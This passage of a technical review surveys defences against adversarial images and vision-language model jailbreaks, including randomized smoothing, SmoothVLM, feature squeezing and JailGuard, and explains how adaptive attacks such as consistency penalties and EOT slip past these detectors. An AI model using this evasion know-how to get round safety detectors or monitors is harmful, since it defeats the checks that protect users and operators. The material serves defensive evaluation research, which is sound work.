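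In the original evaluation, the attacker trained a small neural network to approximate each transformation and used that network's gradient. Each output pixel of these networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so they could not approximate a crop, which moves pixels much further. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this method with other ways of getting a gradient.

| Gradient used by the attacker | Accuracy of BaRT |
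|---|---|
| No attack | 88% |
| Trained imitations, as in the original evaluation | 52% |
| Pretending that every transformation does nothing | 36% |
| True gradients where they exist, imitations elsewhere | 25% |

Even the crudest replacement beat the trained networks. The remaining 25% is not much, since guessing among ten categories would give 10%.

They then built the strongest random defence they could. It drew on 33 kinds of transformation, all with usable gradients, and an automatic search tuned their strengths and frequencies. A better attack lowered the defence's accuracy from 89% to 6%, while ordinary EOT lowered it only to 71%.

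The better attack also averages over random transformations, but its gradient estimates vary less from one draw to the next. Sitawarin and colleagues explain why this matters with a standard result for simple cases, in which the error after T steps is of the order of

1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures the spread of the gradient estimates. When σ is large, the second term dominates and more steps help only slowly. To reduce the spread, they averaged the classifier's raw scores across copies before computing the loss, and gave more weight to the steadier gradient paths through the network. They also used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next and so evens out random errors. With the momentum method alone, accuracy fell to 23%. With the other two changes but no momentum, it fell to 51%. The full attack still needed more than 1,000 steps before it stopped improving, so randomness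 did make the attacker work harder.

An adversarially trained network with no randomness kept 37% accuracy on the same images, although it labelled only 78% of clean ones correctly. Combining random transformations with adversarial training gave 9% accuracy, probably because the attack was too slow to supply strong training examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, the combination reached 41%, but adversarial training alone reached 45% to 47%.

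A few months later, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still described BaRT as one of the few defences that had withstood attacks tailored to them. The 6% figure belongs to a different defence, and the retest did not attack the original BaRT on all of ImageNet. But better gradients alone let the attacker cut accuracy from 52% to 25%, so the 2019 figures are probably far too high.

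The other re-evaluation tested whether attackers needed EOT at all. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues returned to five random defences that earlier researchers had broken and attacked them with one random draw per step. The earlier attack on Xie and colleagues' resizing and padding succeeded every time using 30,000 gradients (1,000 steps with 30 samples each). The simpler attack also succeeded every time, using 200 gradients. Against the random transformations of Guo and colleagues, it had a 99% success rate with 1,000 gradients. An iterative attack uses a new random transformation at every step, so with small enough steps it averages over the randomness even without EOT.

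### Why more randomness does not solve the problem

A defender can add more randomness, as BaRT did, but heavy randomness also lowers the classifier's accuracy, so the defender has to train it on transformed images to recover that accuracy. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection, because as the classifier becomes less sensitive to the transformation, it behaves more as if the image had not been transformed.

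The proof uses a very simple classifier. Each example is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. An attacker can move the number by up to ε. The classifier's accuracy is Φ(1) on clean examples and Φ(1 − ε) on attacked ones, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

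The defence adds a random number whose average is 1, which shifts the data and spreads it out. The defender can then retrain the classifier to allow for the shift, and finally take a majority vote over many random copies. With ε = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the added noise, the formulas give these results:

| | Correct on clean examples | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack overall |
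|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random shift | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Retrained classifier with voting | 84% | 82% | 69% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, which rises when the defender adds randomness and falls again as the defender restores accuracy. A vote over enough copies returns both to their original values. The last column is even less encouraging, since in this example the random shift never increases the share of attacked examples that the classifier gets right.

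Real classifiers are more complicated, and Gao and colleagues' argument against random defences is about attackers who can compute gradients. In slides for a talk on the work, Gao called such defences "not promising" but added that they still make black-box attacks harder. That could matter for a commercial model whose weights are secret. *Beware the Black-Box* points out that BaRT's designers never tested it against black-box attackers.

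### Randomized smoothing: a vote with a proof

The toy example already used the best possible classifier, so voting could restore it but not improve on it. A deep network's boundary between two labels is more irregular, and voting over noisy copies, called randomized smoothing, can smooth out thin regions where a small change flips the label. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their attacks that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it, as there is for randomized smoothing.

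The defender takes an ordinary classifier f and adds Gaussian noise to the image many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that wins the most votes:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise η is independent for every pixel value and has standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing the winner. If the leading label gets a share pA of the votes and the runner-up a share pB, the winner stays the same for every perturbation whose l2 norm is below

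R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used above.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation moves the cloud's centre. If the centre moves by a small distance D, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, Φ⁻¹(pA) falls by D/σ and Φ⁻¹(pB) rises by D/σ. The two labels tie when these values are equal, and solving for D gives the formula for R.

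Take σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

If the attacker uses only 0.3 of this, the leading label keeps at least 75% of the vote, no matter how well the attacker knows the defence or how long the computation runs.

The radius is small, though. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who changes them all equally and stays within the radius can move each by at most 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017 (0.4/255). The smallest budgets in most attacks on VLMs are many times larger. A larger σ would widen the radius if the vote shares stayed the same, but at σ = 0.5 the noise already has a standard deviation of half the distance from black to white, and the classifier has to recognise the picture through it. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified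 a correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5.

The defender also has to estimate the vote shares by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Sampling can take around 100,000 model runs per image, which might be tolerable for a small classifier but not for a large VLM.

### Why the proof does not cover added text

Written words change relatively few pixels, but by large amounts. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, an l2 change of √3, or about 1.73, which is well beyond the radius of 0.64. Faint text does not fit within the radius either. If each value changes by 8/255, the radius covers about 139 pixels, less than a 12 by 12 square. Zhu's hidden instruction, repeated eight times across a photograph, needs far more pixels than that.

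*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that Gaussian smoothing can only certify a ball in l2 distance, and that researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify other shapes. Certified defences cover any attack inside the stated threat model, as Silva and Najafirad explain, but they give no guarantee against attacks outside it.

The certificate can also cover a wrong answer, because it guarantees only that the answer is stable. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) exploits this by searching for attacked images that the smoothed classifier mislabels and for which the certification procedure guarantees the same wrong label on everything nearby. Lettering that stays legible under the noise could similarly produce a stable vote for the attacker's answer.

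### SmoothVLM

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted voting to VLMs with a defence called SmoothVLM. It targets computed patches, where the attacker can change pixels by any amount but only inside a small rectangle. Using white-box access, the researchers built some patches to make the image's embedding resemble that of a chosen picture, such as a bomb, and others to directly make the model more likely to write a chosen text.

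Their starting point was that these patches are fragile. When they blacked out a large enough random share of the pixels inside the patch, attack success on LLaVA-1.5 fell to around 5%. Blacking out random pixels worked more consistently than swapping their colour channels or replacing them with random colours.

A defender doesn't usually know where the patch is, so SmoothVLM masks the whole image:

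1. It makes N copies of the image and blacks out a random share of the pixels in each, between 5% and 20% in the tests.
2. The VLM answers separately for each copy.
3. A second language model, Vicuna-30B, judges whether each answer achieves the attacker's goal.
4. SmoothVLM takes a majority vote on that judgement and returns one of the answers that agree with the majority.

If each copy escapes the attack independently with probability α, the chance that the vote goes the right way is

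Σ C(N, k) · αᵏ · (1 − α)^(N−k), for k from N/2 to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N, and N is even. With ten copies, this gives 99% for α = 0.8 and 83% for α = 0.6, but only 37% for α = 0.4. Voting therefore helps only if most copies already escape the attack. Sun and colleagues derive a lower bound for α, but it depends on how fragile the patch is and on an assumed allowance for the damage from masking the rest of the picture. Cohen and colleagues' proof needs no such assumptions about the attack beyond its size.

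In tests with 300 successful attack images, SmoothVLM reduced attack success to between 0% and 5% on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. The answers recovered the meaning of the original picture in about 67% to 95% of cases. Masking only 5% of the pixels could stop the attacker's text from appearing but often failed to restore a correct description, so doing both well required more masking and more copies. Ten copies need far less computation than 100,000 runs, but the process still took just under a minute per image, which is slow for someone waiting for an answer.

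The judge is a weak point in the design. In the formal definition, it compares each answer with the attacker's intended text, which a real defender would not have. A deployed system would need a judge that can recognise an injected answer without that text, and its mistakes would add to the error rate.

Sun and colleagues tested an adaptive attack in which the attacker had full knowledge of the masking and used EOT to optimise the patch over random masks. The attack's success rate stayed extremely low after 8,000 steps, which took about 50 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. They suggest that VLMs are harder targets than classifiers because the attacker has to control a whole sequence of words, or match hundreds of token embeddings at once, instead of changing one label.

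That may be true, but the test resembles those that misled earlier researchers. Plain EOT also left BaRT's tuned successor with 71% accuracy, but a better optimiser reduced that to 6%. For patches that target a chosen text, Sun and colleagues argued that EOT would be intractable because it would need at least ten times as much computation, much as Xie and colleagues had argued about their 12,528 patterns. Zhang and colleagues' visible patch, which Gaussian noise barely weakened, also suggests that some patches are less fragile, although they did not test it with masking.

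Sun and colleagues say that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to perturbations spread over the whole image, which they found extremely hard to defend against when the attacker adapts. They did not test readable text. Random masking is unlikely to offer much protection against such text, because a word in large letters is still legible with a fifth of its pixels blacked out.

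## Feature squeezing: detecting an attack by comparing two answers

SmoothVLM and randomized smoothing use altered copies of an image to get a better answer. A detector only has to flag an attack, which sounds easier. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes an early detector for image classifiers. The detector runs the classifier on the incoming image and on simplified copies, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much.

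### The squeezers and the score

Xu and colleagues reasoned that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the extra detail. They used three kinds of "squeezer", their name for a transformation that removes some of this detail.

Colour-depth reduction is the rounding that Guo and colleagues called bit-depth reduction. Xu and colleagues went as low as one bit, which makes every pixel black (0) or white (1), so even a change of 0.3 can disappear. A median filter uses a small window and removes isolated changes, such as a lone white pixel on a dark background. Non-local means searches a wider area for patches that resemble the one around a pixel and averages them, which cancels noise but keeps edges.

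Different squeezers work against different perturbations. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, one-bit rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100% against a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits how much each pixel can change. Against a version that makes large changes to a few pixels, rounding left accuracy at 0%, but a 3 by 3 median filter raised it to between 59% and 67%.

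The detector therefore uses several squeezers and takes the largest disagreement as its score:

score(x) = max over squeezers s of ‖ g(x) − g(s(x)) ‖₁

Here g(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the labels, and the l1 norm adds up the absolute differences. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.2, 0.8) for a squeezed copy. The distance is |0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4, on a scale from 0 for identical outputs to 2 for complete confidence in two different labels. If another squeezed copy gives (0.8, 0.2), its distance is 0.2, but the score remains 1.4 because it is the largest distance. One squeezer that undoes the perturbation is therefore enough to flag an image, but one that damages a harmless image can also cause it to be flagged.

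Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless images, at a level that no more than 5% of them exceeded. The thresholds were 0.0029 for MNIST, 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 1.21 for ImageNet. Squeezing a black-and-white digit hardly changes the classifier's output, but on CIFAR-10 about one harmless picture in 20 has more than half of its probability move to other labels. With a threshold this high, an attack can go undetected even when squeezing changes the classifier's answer. If the original gets 0.75 for the wrong label and 0.25 for the right one, and the squeezed copies get the reverse, the score is 1.0, which is below the CIFAR-10 threshold, so the wrong answer passes.

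### Detection rates and false alarms

Xu and colleagues tested the detector with nine to eleven attacks per dataset, none of which was adapted to the squeezers. They used half of the images to set the threshold and the other half to measure the results.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Successful attacks detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, median filter | 98.15% | 3.98% |
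| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, median filter, non-local means | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, median filter, non-local means | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The averages conceal large differences between attacks. The detector caught at least 91% of the Carlini-Wagner images on the two colour datasets, but only 21% of the FGSM images on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. It caught 55% of the iterative FGSM images on CIFAR-10 and 64% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspected that the detector missed these older attacks because they make larger perturbations. That explanation fits plain FGSM but not the iterative version. On CIFAR-10, the iterative version's perturbations were smaller, by l2 norm, than those of one Carlini-Wagner attack that the detector caught at least 98% of the time.

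The false alarm rate on ImageNet also exceeded the 5% target when the detector ran on new images. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a much worse case, in which a detector appeared to catch every adaptive attack. The researchers had set its threshold using the same images they used to fit the detector, and its false alarm rate on new harmless images was 77%.

Even a 5% false alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 images are attacks. At the CIFAR-10 rates, the detector would catch about 85 of them and flag about 4,900 harmless images, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images would be attacks. Xu and colleagues lowered the CIFAR-10 false alarm rate to 1.28% to compare their detector with another one, and at that rate it caught only 62% of successful attacks.

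How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system does after flagging an input. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) suggests sending a flagged upload to a human moderator, asking for a second proof of identity at a biometric login, or bringing a self-driving car to a safe stop. Researchers who use feature squeezing only as a baseline can tolerate far more false alarms. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, sets its threshold at a false-alarm rate of 20%.

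Xu and colleagues' detector also flagged 20% to 25% of failed attacks, so the operator of an online classifier might notice a client who keeps trying before an attack succeeds.

### An attacker who makes the copies agree

To evade the detector, an attacker needs an image that the classifier gets wrong both before and after squeezing. The attacker can build this into the search by minimising

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · J(x′) + k · ‖ g(x′) − g(s(x′)) ‖₁

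The first term keeps the perturbation small, and J is a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. These two terms make up the ordinary Carlini-Wagner objective. The last term penalises disagreement between the original and the squeezed copy. The weights are c and k. Suppose the second label is wrong and the search ends with outputs of (0.10, 0.90) and (0.15, 0.85). The score is then only 0.1.

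He, Wei and colleagues (2017) carried out such an attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Xu and colleagues, who later ran the code, describe it as adding a penalty of this form, but the 2017 paper describes it slightly differently. He, Wei and colleagues ran two copies of the classifier, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and followed the gradients of both. Colour rounding has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the calculation, started the search from several random points, and kept only images whose full score was below the threshold.

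The attack succeeded on every image in a sample of 100 per dataset. The table gives the average l2 size of the perturbation.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Colour-depth reduction alone | 3.86 | 0.95 |
| Median filter alone (2 by 2) | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| Detector using both | 4.76 | 0.60 |

On MNIST, the attacked images scored 0.209 on average, below the threshold of 0.3076. On CIFAR-10, they averaged 0.168 while harmless images averaged 0.225, so the attacked images looked less suspicious than the harmless ones.

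Surprisingly, the CIFAR-10 detector was easier to fool than colour-depth reduction alone. This may be because the detector allows small differences between the two answers. An image can get 0.55 for the wrong label while its rounded copy gets 0.45, and the score is only 0.2. To defeat rounding alone, the attacker has to get the rounded copy misclassified too.

Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on MNIST with a different classifier and their newer threshold of 0.0029, about a hundred times stricter. They also tried choosing the cutoff between black and white at random to make the detector unpredictable. The table gives the attack's success rate for three goals.

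| Detector and attacker | Any wrong label | The next digit | The least likely digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Random cutoff | 17% | 16% | 8% |
| Random cutoff, attacker plans for three cutoffs | 47% | 35% | 29% |

The attacker recovered most of the losses by planning for only three cutoffs, a small-scale version of EOT. Xu and colleagues objected that many of the successful images were unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. When they limited each pixel's change to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack on the fixed detector succeeded at most 1% of the time. They did not run this test on colour pictures, for which their thresholds are much looser.

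Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested colour pictures with the same classifiers and thresholds, without adapting their attacks to the squeezers. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting, the margin by which the wrong label's raw score must exceed the others. When the margin is large, the classifier is likely to give the same wrong answer for the attacked picture and its squeezed copies.

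Raising the setting from Xu and colleagues' value of 10 to 50 increased the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 96% and the average l2 size of the perturbation from 0.27 to 1.42. Iterative FGSM succeeded every time with a budget of about 18/255. On MNIST, every attack that got past the detector changed some pixels by well over 0.3. The limit therefore seems to protect the digits, at least against these attacks, but a fairly ordinary perturbation budget defeats the detector on colour pictures.

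### Combining several weak detectors

If three detectors each missed 20% of attacks, and their misses were unrelated, only 0.8% of attacks would escape all three. Feature squeezing combines squeezers for different kinds of perturbation for a similar reason. But an attacker who knows all the detectors can search for images that they all miss.

He and colleagues tested this with three detectors that other researchers had designed separately. One is a neural network trained to tell clean images from attacked ones, and another does the same from the classifier's internal values. The third checks whether those internal values are unusual. Each detector produces a number that is above zero when it suspects an attack. The combined system raises an alarm if any of them does:

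D(x) = max( D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x) ) > 0

The attacker can use gradients to push D below zero, just as with a single detector. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation needed to fool the classifier rose 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, when the attacker also had to evade all three detectors. He and colleagues still considered the larger perturbation imperceptible.

This is partly because the detectors share weaknesses. Images that He and colleagues made to evade only the first network also fooled the third detector 96% of the time, and images made to evade the second fooled it 92% of the time. Images made against the third detector fooled the first network only 21% of the time and the second only 18%. Adding a detector can therefore make the attack harder, but by much less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest.

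*ATHENA* (2020) gives a more optimistic view of weak defences. It trains a separate classifier for each of many transformations and combines their predictions, because different transformations work best against different attacks. But that finding comes from comparing separate attacks, whereas He and colleagues' attacker optimises a single image against every component at once.

Recent results on adaptive attackers vary. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, none of the detectors that measure distance in a classifier's internal values resisted an attacker who could compute gradients through them. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a better result for a detector that compares the outputs of two models. The attacker added a consistency term much like the one above, which made the outputs more alike. Even when that term had a weight of 0.995, the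 detector still scored an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one about 95% of the time. Two models may be harder to deceive together than one model run on two similar pictures. But the detector's designers ran this test themselves, and Xu and colleagues' adaptive test of their own detector also gave a much better result than Sharma and Chen's test of it.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

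Repeated failures do not prove that a good comparison detector is impossible, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason to doubt that one can be built. Tramèr counts a detector as robust on an image, up to a distance ε, if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either labels it correctly or rejects it. He proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that labels every altered version correctly up to a distance ε/2, without rejecting any, for at least as large a share of images.

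The classifier works in two steps:

1. It runs the detector on the incoming image x̂ and returns the label if the detector accepts the image.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

Suppose that ε is 8 and the attacker has moved a clean image x by a distance of 4. If the detector rejects the result, the classifier searches everything within 4 of it. The search will find something, because x itself lies in that area and the detector accepts x. It may find another image x′ first, but

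d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 4 + 4 = 8

The detector gives the correct label to every image that it accepts within 8 of x, so the label of x′ is also correct.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because two errors cannot turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

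The search in the second step is far too slow to run with a real neural network, so the theorem does not give a usable classifier. But the construction needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does, and that nobody knows how to make them much more robust with extra computation alone. A claim to detect attacks at ε should therefore surprise us about as much as a claim to classify attacked images correctly at ε/2. If someone found a way to gain robustness from computation alone, the argument would be much weaker.

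Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report robust accuracy, he estimated a minimum by subtracting the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, this gave 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56% at an l2 distance of 4. The best known classifier had a robust accuracy of 10% at a distance of 2. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier much more robust than the best available, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against attackers who did not adapt to them.

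Feature squeezing is one of the 12, with an implied accuracy of at least 67% on ImageNet, compared with 54% for the best classifier. This entry looks doubtful because Xu and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labelled only 68% of clean images correctly with its first choice, and the formula gives about 46% when applied to their overall detection figures. Tramèr may have counted a label as correct if it was among the classifier's top five. Sharma and Chen defeated feature squeezing, which is stronger evidence against it.

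The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier robust at ε/2 yields an equally slow detector robust at ε. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. A detector can thus handle perturbations about twice as large, a real but limited advantage.

The proof requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the rule behind the 4 + 4 = 8 step. The usual measure of a visible patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey this rule, so Tramèr's result does not apply directly to patches.

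It also concerns only classifiers. If a classifier gives different labels to two copies of a picture that should have one label, at least one label must be wrong. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) points out that this reasoning fails for generative tasks, where two different answers can both be acceptable. A VLM might describe one copy of a photograph as "a dog on a beach" and another as "a brown terrier by the sea", and a detector has to recognise that these answers do not conflict. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some generative tasks, detecting an attacked input is strictly harder than correcting the model's output.

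## JailGuard: comparing a model's answers to eight altered copies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JailGuard*, extend the approach of feature squeezing from labels to free text. They run a VLM on eight variants of an input and turn its answers into numbers that can be compared. (They are not the team behind *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, whose first two authors are also called Zhang.)

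JailGuard relies on attacks being more fragile than harmless inputs. Attackers usually find a working input through a long search or a carefully built template, so a small edit is likely to break it and completely change the model's answer. A harmless question about a photograph should get much the same answer when the photograph is slightly blurred. JailGuard therefore fails if an attack survives the edits or if the edits change the answer to a harmless question.

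### From eight answers to an alarm

For an image, the detector works as follows:

1. It makes eight variants of the image with random edits.
2. The VLM answers the user's request once for each variant.
3. A language-processing library, spaCy, looks up a list of numbers for each word of an answer and averages these lists into one vector, V.
4. JailGuard computes the cosine similarity of every pair of answers. Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1.
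5. It divides each answer's similarities by their total, so that they add up to 1.
6. It compares these rows of shares with each other, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
7. It raises an alarm if any of the resulting values reaches 0.025.

In symbols, steps 4 to 6 are

S(i,j) = Vᵢ · Vⱼ / ( ‖Vᵢ‖ ‖Vⱼ‖ )

Qᵢ(k) = S(i,k) / Σₘ S(i,m)

D(i,j) = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) · log( Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k) )

where i, j, k and m each run over the eight answers. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The rows aren't really probabilities, but they have the right form because they add up to 1. An answer that resembles all the others has an even row, while an answer that resembles only itself has a row with one large share.

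The exact formula does not seem to matter much. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the divergence with a squared difference between rows, average accuracy on a sample of text inputs fell only from 80.4% to 78.2%. Other ways of turning answers into vectors changed accuracy by less than two points.

JailGuard also flags any input for which all eight answers contain a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", whatever the divergence. Divergence alone would miss an attack that the edits break in all eight variants, because the model may refuse every time and the refusals would look alike. The rule also flags harmless requests that the model always refuses, but the users who sent them would not have got a useful answer anyway.

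### A worked example with three answers

Suppose there are only three answers. A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and C has a similarity of 0.5 to both.

| | Similarity to A, B, C | Total | Shares after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.95, 0.5 | 2.45 | 0.408, 0.388, 0.204 |
| B | 0.95, 1, 0.5 | 2.45 | 0.388, 0.408, 0.204 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2.00 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.500 |

With natural logarithms, the divergence of A from C is

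0.408 · ln(0.408/0.25) + 0.388 · ln(0.388/0.25) + 0.204 · ln(0.204/0.5) ≈ 0.200 + 0.170 − 0.183 = 0.187

This is more than seven times the threshold, so JailGuard flags the input. The measure is not symmetric, and the divergence of C from A is slightly larger, at 0.216. The divergence between A and B is only 0.001. If all three pairs had a similarity of 0.95, every divergence would be about 0.0009 and the input would pass.

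A single odd answer among eight can also trigger the alarm. If the other seven have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, the alarm goes off once the eighth's similarity to them falls below about 0.7. JailGuard therefore needs only some of the copies to escape an attack, unlike a majority vote. If ten copies each escape 40% of the time, SmoothVLM's majority vote would be right in only 37% of cases, but the ten copies would include both successes and failures more than 99% of the time.

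The margin can be small in practice. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 explained how to rob a bank when given one variant of an attacked image and refused when given others. The divergence between its answers was 0.05, only twice the threshold. In a test with text, the answers to a harmless question about whether Antarctica lies at the North or South Pole had a divergence of 0.11, because a few of them expressed the same fact in very different words.

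### The ten edits and the default mix

JailGuard has ten edits for images, which Zhang and colleagues call mutators.

| Mutator | What it does |
|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | Mirrors the image left to right |
| Vertical flip | Turns the image upside down as a mirror image |
| Random rotation | Rotates it by 0 to 180 degrees and cuts off whatever leaves the frame |
| Crop and resize | Cuts out part of it and changes the size |
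| Random mask | Puts a small black patch in a random place |
| Random solarization | Inverts every pixel value above a random level |
| Random greyscale | Removes the colour |
| Gaussian blur | Blurs it by a random amount |
| Colour jitter | Changes the brightness and hue |
| Random posterization | Reduces the number of colour levels, like bit-depth reduction |

Different edits break different attacks, so the default version picks the edit for each copy at random. It chooses rotation with probability 0.34, blur with 0.45 and posterization with 0.21. An optimisation program found these probabilities by trying combinations on 70% of the test data.

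On average, the eight variants include about 2.7 rotated copies, 3.6 blurred ones and 1.7 posterized ones. The chance that none is rotated is 0.66⁸, or under 4%, so nearly every image has at least one rotated copy. This matters for harmless images because rotation can easily change the right answer. For instance, an arrow that pointed left may point up after the edit, and text may become unreadable.

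### The test on MiniGPT-4

The image test used 400 attacks and 600 harmless inputs. In 200 of the attacks, the image carried an adversarial perturbation computed to make MiniGPT-4 produce harmful content. The other 200 were typographic attacks, which moved the most sensitive words of a harmful request into the image. Half of these put the words in a picture generated by Stable Diffusion, and the other half on a blank background. Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that worked on MiniGPT-4.

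The default mix classified 82.90% of the 1,000 inputs correctly. Its recall, the share of attacks it flagged, was 88.25%. A detector that flagged nothing would have been 60% accurate, because 60% of the inputs were harmless. The best rival in the test, which asks the VLM whether the input and its response are harmful, had 70.70% accuracy and only 34% recall. But it let through about 95% of the harmless inputs, far more than JailGuard did.

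The table gives the share of correct decisions for each kind of input.

| Edits used | Perturbations | Text in generated pictures | Text on blank images | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 86.5% | 70% | 66% | 82.17% |
| Blur only | 87% | 70% | 61% | 81.67% |
| Posterization only | 88% | 70% | 57% | 81.67% |
| Default mix | 92% | 92% | 77% | 79.33% |

The perturbations behave as the fragility assumption predicts. They depend on exact pixel values, which all three edits disturb, so even the weakest of the ten edits caught 81.5% of them. Large letters on a blank background stay readable when exact pixel values change, including after blur or posterization. Posterization was the weakest of the three edits against these letters. Rotation was the strongest, probably because tilted or upside-down words are harder for the model to read.

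For text in generated pictures, each edit on its own caught 70% and the mix caught 92%, which is harder to explain. A likely reason is that these images contain both a scene and words, while text on a blank background has no scene to describe. Blurring may change how the model reads the words, and rotation may change how it describes the scene, so mixing the edits gives the answers more ways to differ.

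Mixing the edits also makes the answers to harmless images differ more, and the mix passed slightly fewer harmless images than any of its three edits did alone. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the mix's errors were on inputs that one of its edits alone would have classified correctly. Avoiding all of those errors would raise accuracy to 98.20%, but JailGuard can't determine in advance which edit an input needs.

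These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mix using 70% of the data, then reported results for all of it. The harmless inputs came from the public training data of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, so MiniGPT-4 may have answered some of them more consistently than it would answer unfamiliar questions. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to retune the settings for their own model, and warn that the results may not hold for new kinds of attack.

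The test also provides little evidence about visual prompt injection. All 400 image attacks are ordinary jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get content that the model should refuse. An edit that breaks a jailbreak changes the answer a lot, from harmful instructions to a refusal, but an edit that breaks a hidden instruction to add a link to a correct answer removes only the link.

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on instructions injected into text. It caught 70% to 99% of them, depending on the type, with a false alarm rate of about 14%. But in their main example, the injected instruction replaces the user's whole task, which again changes the entire answer.

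### What happens when attacks are rare

In the test, 74% of JailGuard's alarms were real, because 40% of the inputs were attacks. Ordinary users send far fewer. Take the rate from the feature-squeezing example, one attack in every 1,000 images:

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | about 88 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | about 20,650 |

Only 88 of about 20,740 alarms (0.4%) would be real. A person who checked every alarm would look at about 235 images for each attack found. If the system blocked flagged images instead, a fifth of harmless requests would fail.

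For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20.67% to about 0.09%, with no loss of recall. Some detectors of jailbreaks in text come close to this. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for its own system and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. JailGuard's rate on images is 9 to 200 times as high, though rates for text and images aren't directly comparable.

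A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1 and found that accuracy on images was usually highest between 0.01 and 0.03. That range suits a test set in which 40% of the inputs are attacks. If only one input in 1,000 were an attack, false alarms would outnumber missed attacks by far more, and an operator would probably choose a much higher threshold.

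### The cost of the extra answers

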